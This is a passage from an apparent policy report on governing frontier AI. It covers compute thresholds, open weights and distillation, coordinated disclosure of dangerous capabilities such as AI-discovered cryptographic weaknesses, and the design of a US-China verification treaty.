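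OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. This measure might age better than compute, but Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss even though their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140. A regulator therefore has to test what the finished model can do, which is manageable for a few large developers but not for everyone who fine-tunes a model.

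The EU exempts nearly all fine-tuning from the duties it places on model providers. A developer who modifies a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unknown for a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The three-hour fine-tuning job described above used about 1/800,000 of that limit. Because the limit measures only compute, it spares small businesses but also exempts fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, which can take only a few hours.

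### Released weights and distillation

A company that runs its own model can block a user, fix a flaw or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses all three options, because each download is a complete working model that its owner can copy. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies continued to circulate. A licence can forbid harmful use, but the developer cannot detect a breach.

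In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about three months on average. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may therefore be available for anyone to download within a year.

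Distillation can spread capabilities without any release. A developer sends questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into a passable chatbot with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train several smaller ones. One of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

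The owner of a closed model can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, but this means analysing customers' requests, and a distiller can divide the work among many accounts. If the stronger model has open weights, nobody can monitor its use in this way. Distillation also undermines compute thresholds, because the weaker model's total leaves out most of the computing behind its abilities. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention computing used to train or run another model that supplied the answers.

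### The case for openness

Academics and open-source developers see themselves as doing useful work that depends on open models, not as a gap in a verification system. In their view, science requires that other people can repeat an experiment, and nobody can repeat one on a closed model that its owner may change or withdraw at any time. Much research on how models work internally, including safety research, needs access to their weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to a company, and speakers of a small language can adapt one even if no company would profit from doing it for them.

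They also object that if only licensed companies may train or share capable models, a handful of firms and governments will decide what everybody else can build. Compliance would be hardest for people with no legal department, and could cost more than the training run itself. The Commission accepted part of this argument. A spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The EU also exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) adds that models developed for research can be exempt too.

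Supporters of open release ask how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do with a search engine or a closed model. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks. That was a sound answer for the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as models improve, because a search engine can't guide somebody through a difficult experiment and a closed model may refuse to. Tests can settle part of the disagreement by measuring how much a particular model helps people with a dangerous task.

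### What governments could do

Exempting small developers is the cheapest policy and protects research best. It works as long as small-scale training can't produce anything catastrophic, so governments would have to keep checking that this remains true.

Duties on intermediaries would reach further. Cloud companies could check customers' identities and report large training jobs, much as banks report large payments. But if training efficiency improved sixfold each year, matching today's 10^26-operation run three years from now would take only about 13,400 chip-days, which a customer could divide among several providers. The providers would notice only if they pooled information about their customers. Websites that host models could require test results and remove dangerous files. This would stop casual users, but determined ones could share files directly.

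Testing can change the outcome only if it happens before a model's weights are released. Testers should first try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, since some users will. A pass wouldn't be permanent, because better tools and methods can draw new abilities out of the same weights.

Governments could also restrict some research, as Scher and colleagues propose for work that advances towards superintelligence. This would address what erodes the thresholds. But governments would have to monitor individual researchers, and the restrictions would also cover ideas that make AI cheaper for harmless purposes.

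The remaining option is to accept that capabilities will spread and prepare for it by fixing software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling medical supplies. These defences work wherever an attacker got the model, and they don't require inspectors. If closed models continue to reach new capabilities first, defenders get a few months' warning, which may be enough time to patch a program but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

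These policies can be combined, but testing before release deserves priority because strong open-weight models still come from visible developers. Training gpt-oss-120B took the equivalent of about 1,450 H100s running for 100 days. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, however, 16 chips could train an equivalent model in about six weeks by the end of 2028, three years after Scher and colleagues proposed their cap. Release tests would then miss many developers, so governments should build defences before that happens.

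### Closer to chemistry and biology

The nuclear comparison is fair for large clusters of chips, but not for a downloaded model or a published training method, which anyone can copy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better legal model for small-scale work. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for medical or other research doesn't have to declare it and is exempt from routine checks, although the ban on weapons still applies. An AI agreement could treat universities in the same way. Like the convention's schedules, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower limit for more dangerous work. Its reporting threshold was 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The comparison with chemicals fails in one respect, because 100 chips can do more each year while a nerve agent doesn't become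 deadlier.

Biology is an even closer physical comparison, because cells can multiply much as model weights can be copied, and ordinary laboratories can do dangerous work. Biology has no treaty inspectors, so safety depends in practice on reviews of risky experiments, registers of dangerous germs, and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Cloud companies and model hosts could run similar checks. But someone with a DNA sequence still needs materials and laboratory skill to make a virus, while someone who downloads a model can use it within minutes. Supplier checks are therefore likely to achieve less for AI than for biology once the weights are public.

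## Disclosing dangerous capabilities and findings

Defenders can use the months before a capability spreads only if someone tells them it exists. The developer usually knows first, because it tests its models before anyone else can use them. But a warning can do harm if it reaches attackers or arrives before anyone can act on it, so it needs more care than a routine report, such as one on how a company divides its compute.

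People use the word "disclosure" for reporting what a model can do, for reporting a weakness that AI has found in another system, and for publishing research that could help others do harm:

| What somebody discloses | Who knows first | Who usually hears next | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's capability, such as expert help with a virus | The developer | Government testers and selected users | On release, often in a system card (the developer's public report on a model) |
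| A weakness in another system | Whoever ran the AI | Whoever can fix the system | When a fix is ready or a deadline passes |
| Dangerous research | The researchers | Colleagues and journal reviewers | On publication, at the same time as attackers |

A single discovery can raise several disclosure questions. If a model breaks a code, its developer has to decide whether to announce that the model can do this, whom to tell that the code is broken, and whether to publish the method.

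### Warning whoever can fix a flaw

Security researchers have a standard procedure for software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker.
2. The finder sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45.
3. The maker prepares a fix. If several products share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can warn all their makers.
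4. The maker releases the fix, and the finder publishes the details then or soon afterwards.

The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report. But once the maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

This procedure came under strain in October 2026, after security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, but word of the flaws had already leaked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into vulnerable decoy servers that a researcher had set up, but SC Media UK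 had found no reports of mass attacks.

PHP's source code is public, so an attacker who hears only a rumour of a critical flaw can use an AI model to search for it. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is therefore riskier than it used to be. People who find flaws can reduce the risk by telling fewer people and sending a proposed fix with the report.

### Reporting what a model can do

No single developer can fix a dangerous capability. If one model can help design a virus, its developer can restrict that model, but other developers' models may soon have the same ability. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes a similar problem with flaws in AI models. Many flaws carry over from one model to another, so a report about one product can put others at risk before anyone has fixed them. The paper proposes a central body to pass each report to everyone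 who needs it.

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted the software procedure to capabilities. In their plan for the United States, a finder, such as a developer or outside tester, sends evidence of a capability to a coordinator. The coordinator judges how serious it is and passes it on to the agencies and companies that can prepare a defence. A report on virus design, for example, might go to health officials and to firms that sell synthetic DNA. In a follow-up, IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* recommends that Congress make the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security the coordinator and require developers to send it their test results. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

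Apollo Research wants developers to report even earlier, as soon as they notice signs that a dangerous capability is developing. This gives defenders more time but produces more false alarms, and the coordinator would need enough experts to sort through them.

Only parts of the plan exist. Anthropic described an early trial of confidential reporting between AI companies in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, and in 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies also talk to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. But Congress hasn't created a coordinator or required developers to report capabilities. The gap is largest in biology, where government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about risks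 from AI, according to War on the Rocks, though they have one for cyber attacks.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The biggest test of disclosure so far concerned encryption. Websites and banks protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve without a secret key. Governments are replacing the two main families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, with "post-quantum" algorithms, which rely on different mathematics and should also withstand future quantum computers.

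*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. According to the article's text, as reposted on LessWrong (interstice, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

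The public learned about it within a week:

- **30 November:** Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum algorithms. Independent cryptographers said it wasn't practical.
- **2 December:** The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to post-quantum algorithms faster, citing other discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. In a separate statement, it and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to switch.
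- **3 December:** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use.
- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they would move their own systems to the new algorithms by mid-2027.

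Withholding the names didn't stop people from guessing, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The head of Cloudflare, which had received a private briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might be safe for now. Although these were inferences, they show that advice to replace certain algorithms can hint at which ones are weak.

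Others imagined far worse. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes fears that banks were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable, and calls the process "messy and confusing". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply. Some of this confusion was avoidable, because Anthropic's paper came out two days before the NSA's warning and nobody explained publicly at the time that they concerned different discoveries.

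| | Cryptographic weaknesses | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Who heard first | The US government, then Britain and some companies | The people who maintain PHP |
| What defenders must do | Replace algorithms, which can take years | Install an update |
| What stayed secret | Algorithms, methods and dates of discovery | The flaws, until word leaked |
| What the public could check | That two companies and two governments gave similar accounts | The repaired code |
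| What rivals could learn | That a weakness exists, and roughly where to look | How the flaws worked, by comparing versions |

Britain's confirmation is the best public evidence that the weaknesses are real. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. An ally without such channels would have learned no more than the public.

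Outsiders can check much more when a company publishes an attack. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected a system in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack, by contrast, only reduces the work needed to break the reduced cipher. A computer-checked proof helps in such cases, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

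Anthropic and OpenAI could have published cryptographic commitments to dated reports of their secret findings, which would have let readers confirm later that the reports hadn't been changed. A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes show that an attack works, which a commitment can't. In March 2026, Google researchers used such a proof to support their estimate of the size of quantum computer needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography, without publishing the attack's design.

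### What the law requires

Most current reporting laws cover accidents and misuse rather than discoveries:

| Rule | What developers report | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
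| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, plus summaries of catastrophic risk from using models internally | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months | Exempt from public records law; the state publishes anonymised summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Developers may redact what they publish |
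| China's 2021 rules on software flaws | Flaws in a company's own network products | 48 hours | Finders may not share unpublished flaws abroad, except with the product's maker |

None of the three Western rules clearly required Anthropic or OpenAI to report the cryptographic weaknesses. Finding a weakness during a safe test harms nobody, so it isn't an incident. The EU code also asks for a detailed safety report on each model, but developers normally submit it when they put the model on the market, and these models were unreleased. California's quarterly summaries come closest to requiring disclosure because they cover internal use, but they could arrive too late.

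At the federal level, the companies have made only voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In August, the think tank IFP recommended that Congress legislate on incident reporting and give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

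China's rules for public chatbots require a security assessment before launch, mainly to control what the chatbots say. Its rules on software flaws are more relevant here because they require very early reports to the state. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that runs on millions of servers, and told its maintainers in the United States. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

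### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also warn people by letting them use the model before everyone else. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watching for misuse between releases. Today's developers more often give the full model to selected defenders first. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so they could find and fix flaws before similar models became common. In September OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but said it would initially limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra had reached "critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework.

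The head start ends when somebody else releases a comparable model, which may take about three months if Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models still holds. A bank with a large security team can do a lot in that time, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may not get through all the flaws a model finds. Early access should therefore come with money and staff for such projects.

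Somebody also has to choose who gets access. Aspen Digital argues that the rules for early access should be public, starting with who is eligible, even if technical details remain secret. Some of the decisions currently appear to be secret too. VandeHei compares the government's role to "a secret regulatory regime", and the article reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If the criteria are secret, a hospital or foreign government that is refused access can't appeal against them.

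### Keeping research secret

Nuclear scientists had to decide what to publish before governments took up the question. In 1940, American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If AI companies suddenly stopped publishing papers on encryption, that could alert a rival in the same way.

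The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, which lawyers call "born secret". The rule has worked best alongside controls on plutonium and enriched uranium, since a weapon design is of little use without those materials. But an attack on encryption may need only a description of the method and some computers. A similar law for AI would cover mathematics with many harmless uses, and it wouldn't bind researchers in other countries.

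In 2011 a US advisory board asked two research teams to publish their work on H5N1 bird flu without details of how they had made the virus spread between ferrets. Officials hoped to give the full methods only to scientists who needed them, but couldn't find a practical way to do so. The board approved revised papers the next year, and the journals published them. AI companies have an advantage because they already know how to restrict access to a model and could hold a dangerous paper under similar controls.

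In 2026, Anthropic published attacks that affected no system in use and withheld those that did, which suggests a workable norm. The norm still needs a rule for when to release the withheld work, and neither company has given a date for doing so.

### Declarations between states

States also disclose information to reassure each other. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations, which are not verified, but in recent years only a little over half have sent them. The Soviet Union's declarations concealed its biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted to in its 1992 declaration. Unverified declarations still have some value, because they record a government's account, which other states can compare with later evidence.

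Nuclear accidents are a closer parallel to dangerous AI discoveries that others need to be warned about. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion until radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station two days later. Within five months, states had negotiated a convention that requires members to notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected as soon as an accident could send radiation across a border. The convention is stronger because other countries can detect the radiation themselves. An AI discovery leaves no such trace, so a state that didn't disclose one would probably not be caught.

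Companies may be more honest in confidential declarations. Krawec compares system cards with the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme and notes that the agency keeps states' declarations confidential. System cards are public, so companies have reason to leave out anything that would help a competitor. An AI agreement could include both a public summary and a fuller confidential report. The US-China channel for AI incidents, announced in September, could carry some warnings about dangerous capabilities.

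### Telling one government first

Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to tell the US government before the public. If they had published the attack, anyone could have used it before banks and governments had time to switch. The government could also warn the operators of secret networks, and its advice carried more authority than a company's.

But the NSA, which received the reports, both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and its record shows why that dual role worries outsiders. In the 1970s, while designing the encryption standard DES, IBM researchers found a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and kept it secret at the NSA's request. They built DES to resist the attack, which protected its users, but designers of other ciphers didn't learn of the attack until academics rediscovered it around 1990. The NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter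 key, and by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a DES key in less than three days.

The NSA later kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and used it for spying. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but in May criminals or spies used the published tool in WannaCry, an attack that disabled more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

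One reply is that the warning protects everybody who acts on it. A Chinese bank can adopt the post-quantum algorithms as easily as an American one, without knowing which old algorithm is weak. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't help with messages already sent. The NSA warns in an advisory that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The United States can do the same, and no upgrade will protect what it has already recorded. Rivals cannot check whether the United States is using the weaknesses, so they will probably assume that it is.

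The companies instead cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it also means that nobody can count on keeping them secret for long. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of secret software flaws within a year. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately within months, which suggests that AI may have raised that rate considerably.

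Suppose a hostile state has a 5% chance each month of finding the same weaknesses. The chance that it had found them would be about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷) by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have switched, and about 92% by the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems. The 5% figure is invented but plausible, and on that assumption Britain should bring forward its deadline, which it hasn't moved.

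Companies could also tell several governments at once, so that no single one gains an advantage, but this would make leaks more likely. If each government independently had a 5% chance of leaking the secret, the risk of a leak would be 23% with five governments and 79% with thirty. Telling rivals would be harder still, because the first to receive the details could use them against everyone else.

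Under a better arrangement, the companies would tell every government at the same time what to replace, but give the details of the attack only to a few defensive agencies that don't spy. The companies would immediately publish a commitment to their findings and set a date for releasing the details, which a government could postpone only by giving reasons to an independent body. The NSA might still learn the details early, since American law gives companies little protection against a determined intelligence agency. But a fixed date would limit how long it could exploit the weaknesses against people who had followed the advice, and other states could eventually check what it had known.

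## Designing the agreement

A channel for reporting AI incidents needs little more than contact points and a rough idea of what to report. An agreement to monitor or limit AI development has to settle many more questions, starting with whose work it covers and who may check that work.

The strictest recent proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt progress towards superintelligent AI, potentially for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the project's scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Daley considers a much less restrictive agreement, in which the two countries warn each other of large training runs but keep competing.

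| | Strict halt (Scher) | Plan A | Warning only (Daley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above 10^24 operations and no research towards superintelligence | No superintelligence before 2040 | No large run without declaration and monitoring |
| Members besides the US and China | Nearly all states | States with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain | Help from states that host chips and cloud services |
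| Who checks | The coalition, plus separate American and Chinese efforts | National regulators, with every member able to check the others | A secretariat that both countries govern |
| After a breach or collapse | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Destruction of computing capacity built since the deal | Consequences that the parties chose in advance |

Chinese and Western researchers have also worked on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn shared goals into checkable claims, rather than drafting a treaty. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the US and China could develop verification tools that both would trust.

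### What to limit

The draft treaty's main limit is on compute. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limit would ban new models at a scale that developers have already passed. People could keep using existing models.

The draft also restricts research, to keep better algorithms from weakening the compute limit. Governments get some warning when progress is gradual, but possibly none from a single invention. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which Scher and colleagues equate to about two years of ordinary progress.

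The restrictions would cover research that advances frontier AI or undermines the agreement's checks, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce them because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Checking training runs could expose a discovery once somebody used it at a monitored site, but not one that a laboratory was saving for later. The small number of skilled people will also make enforcement less easy as AI does more of the research.

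An agreement could limit capabilities or uses instead. One of Cankaya's examples requires a model to pass standard tests before anyone deploys it, even inside the company that made it. Another bans uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they come after at least some of the training. Scher and colleagues want to stop development earlier, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

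Daley's rule requires large training runs to be declared, which avoids the argument over where to set a cap. A breach is fairly simple to define, since it means that somebody made a large run without declaring it. Declaring a run doesn't make it safe, and Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap. It is still a sensible first step, because a cap would need the same declarations.

### Which countries have to join

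Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by threatening sanctions.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how an agreement can encourage countries to join. It restricted members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it covered, and a fund later helped poorer members switch to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. A ban on selling AI chips to non-members could be just as persuasive, because so few countries make the chips.

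Those countries therefore have to be in the agreement from early on. The Netherlands and South Korea could simply sign. Including Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is harder because China claims the island and would not accept it as a state party. The IAEA has worked around this problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan isn't a member of the agency.

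A two-party treaty between the United States and China would give inspectors no right to enter third countries that host data centres for American or Chinese cloud companies. The INF Treaty had the same problem because it covered American missile bases in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. The United States made a separate agreement with those five governments so that Soviet inspectors could visit the bases. It could do the same for an American company's data centre in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

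The parties would also have to deal with smuggled chips. China can't give an honest opening inventory without listing chips that its companies obtained in breach of American export controls. If the United States reserved the right to punish those companies, China would have a strong reason to leave the chips out. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would make the opening inventory more accurate, though it would reward some smugglers.

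### Sharing the benefits

States that give up something valuable will want something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, but such help can also be used to make weapons. India, which never joined that treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

An AI agreement could reduce this risk by giving members access to models that run in monitored data centres, instead of handing over weights or chips, because the host can withdraw that access. However, a country whose hospitals rely on an American or Chinese model may worry that the host will cut it off during a quarrel, so the agreement would need to specify when a host may do so.

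Access is also important to China. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China would therefore probably ask for relief from chip export controls in exchange for accepting inspections. It might also object, at least in public, to an agreement between only two powers. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization open to many countries. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), American and Chinese policy statements differ on the role of bodies such as the United Nations.

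### How to bind private companies

Companies own most of the chips but do not sign treaties, so in Daley's design each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would receive a narrow set of reports drawn from those records.

The national laws that implement a treaty can also weaken it. When the United States implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Other members could hardly expect to get more from their own inspections than the United States allowed at home. Negotiators of an AI treaty could lower this risk by agreeing on the text of the national laws together with the treaty, and by delaying the treaty's start until each legislature has passed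 them.

Companies would also want to know exactly what inspectors may see. Amodo recommends that the parties define a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and keep everything else private, including model weights, customer data and test questions. A narrow set would make inspections easier for a legislature to approve, but inspectors might have no right to investigate something suspicious outside it.

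### Who inspects

Two rivals can inspect each other with their own experts, and each can refuse to host the other's if its own lose access. This becomes unworkable as more states join. If 30 states all inspected one another, there would be 870 pairings of inspector and host, and most states couldn't find enough experts. An international body needs only one arrangement with each state. This helps explain why two-party treaties nearly always use the parties' own inspectors, while larger ones often use an international staff.

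Argentina and Brazil combined the two methods. In 1991 these former nuclear rivals set up a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's facilities. The IAEA also inspects both countries. Daley's jointly governed secretariat could work similarly, with American and Chinese inspectors checking each other's sites and an international body inspecting the other members.

The international inspectors should also have some access to American and Chinese sites. Without it, the other members would have to take the word of the two countries with the most to gain from cheating. Scher and colleagues would give the other members less. Their treaty's Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, though it could admit other powerful states later. They argue that a small council can change the rules quickly.

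### What triggers an inspection

A yearly inspection quota, like the one in New START, is the least confrontational trigger because nobody has to give a reason for a visit. But quota visits find a particular breach only if inspectors happen to pick the right site, so an agreement also needs a way to follow up on specific doubts. In Daley's design, the secretariat compares reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for managed access when the evidence suggests a breach.

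This spares governments from having to accuse each other, as does the automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. But a secretariat that two rivals govern equally could easily deadlock. The parties could prevent this by letting an inspection go ahead unless both sides vote to cancel it, so neither side alone could block a visit to its own territory.

Some findings will remain ambiguous after a visit. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed such ambiguities in the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private from 1973. Soviet officials complained there that satellites couldn't see through the shelters the United States had put over missile silos during building work. The United States eventually made the shelters much smaller. Privacy helped because neither side had to defend itself in public.

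The commission was far less successful with a large radar that American satellites spotted near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Soviet officials insisted it tracked spacecraft and didn't admit until 1989 that it broke a treaty. The six-year dispute over a fixed building did limited harm. But an AI agreement would need deadlines, after which refusing to resolve a serious doubt would itself count as a breach.

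### What follows a breach

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. These could include force against a small country, but force against the United States or China would risk a nuclear war, and both economies are large enough to withstand a great deal of pressure. The most believable threat either can make against the other is to stop complying too. This deters a country that is behind or level with its rival, but has less effect on one that expects its breach to put it far ahead.

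Plan A tries to make progress reversible. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing capacity they had built since it began. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, they could build in third countries, for example the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that a rival could destroy the data centres without attacking its opponent's territory.

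Suppose a country has 10 million chips when the deal starts and 40 million when it collapses. Destroying the 30 million added chips would cut its computing power by three quarters, so a three-month training run would take a year. If the country had cheated by staying in the agreement while it prepared to leave, it would lose most of what it had gained by doing so.

Hackers could target a kill switch, and a rival might be tempted to use it during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan. Putting data centres abroad means trusting the host not to seize them. Both arrangements would put much of a country's economy at risk, and governments are unlikely to accept either unless they are already very afraid of a breach of the agreement.

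Under Daley's proposal, the parties would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what happens in response. Similarly, the 2015 Iran deal let its members bring back UN sanctions after about 30 days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the step. But even an automatic penalty depends on the states that have to carry it out. When Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

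### Military exemptions

Armed forces will ask for exemptions, and a broad one could make the agreement useless. In the invented national accounts used earlier, a country had 2.4 million H100s. If it could exempt 5% of them for military use, those 120,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days. A country could also call almost any project military.

Refusing all exemptions also creates difficulties. Cankaya expects agreements without exemptions to need checks that can withstand a determined adversary. Harack and colleagues foresee severe political barriers to rules on AI in weapons.

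Nuclear safeguards allow a country to withdraw material from inspection for a military purpose other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine. No state had used this exception before Australia and Brazil began discussing arrangements for their planned nuclear submarines. Their main difficulty has been assuring inspectors that the fuel stays in a reactor the inspectors aren't allowed to examine.

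For AI, a workable compromise might be to exempt military uses but not large-scale training. An army could run a model on secret data at a closed site, but any large training run, including a military one, would have to take place at a monitored site. The agreement would also cap the number of chips at closed sites. Inspectors could count the chips as they went in and restrict each site's outside connection without learning what the army used the chips for. The cap would have to be low, and armed forces would have to accept that rivals knew roughly how much computing power they had.

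### Changing the rules

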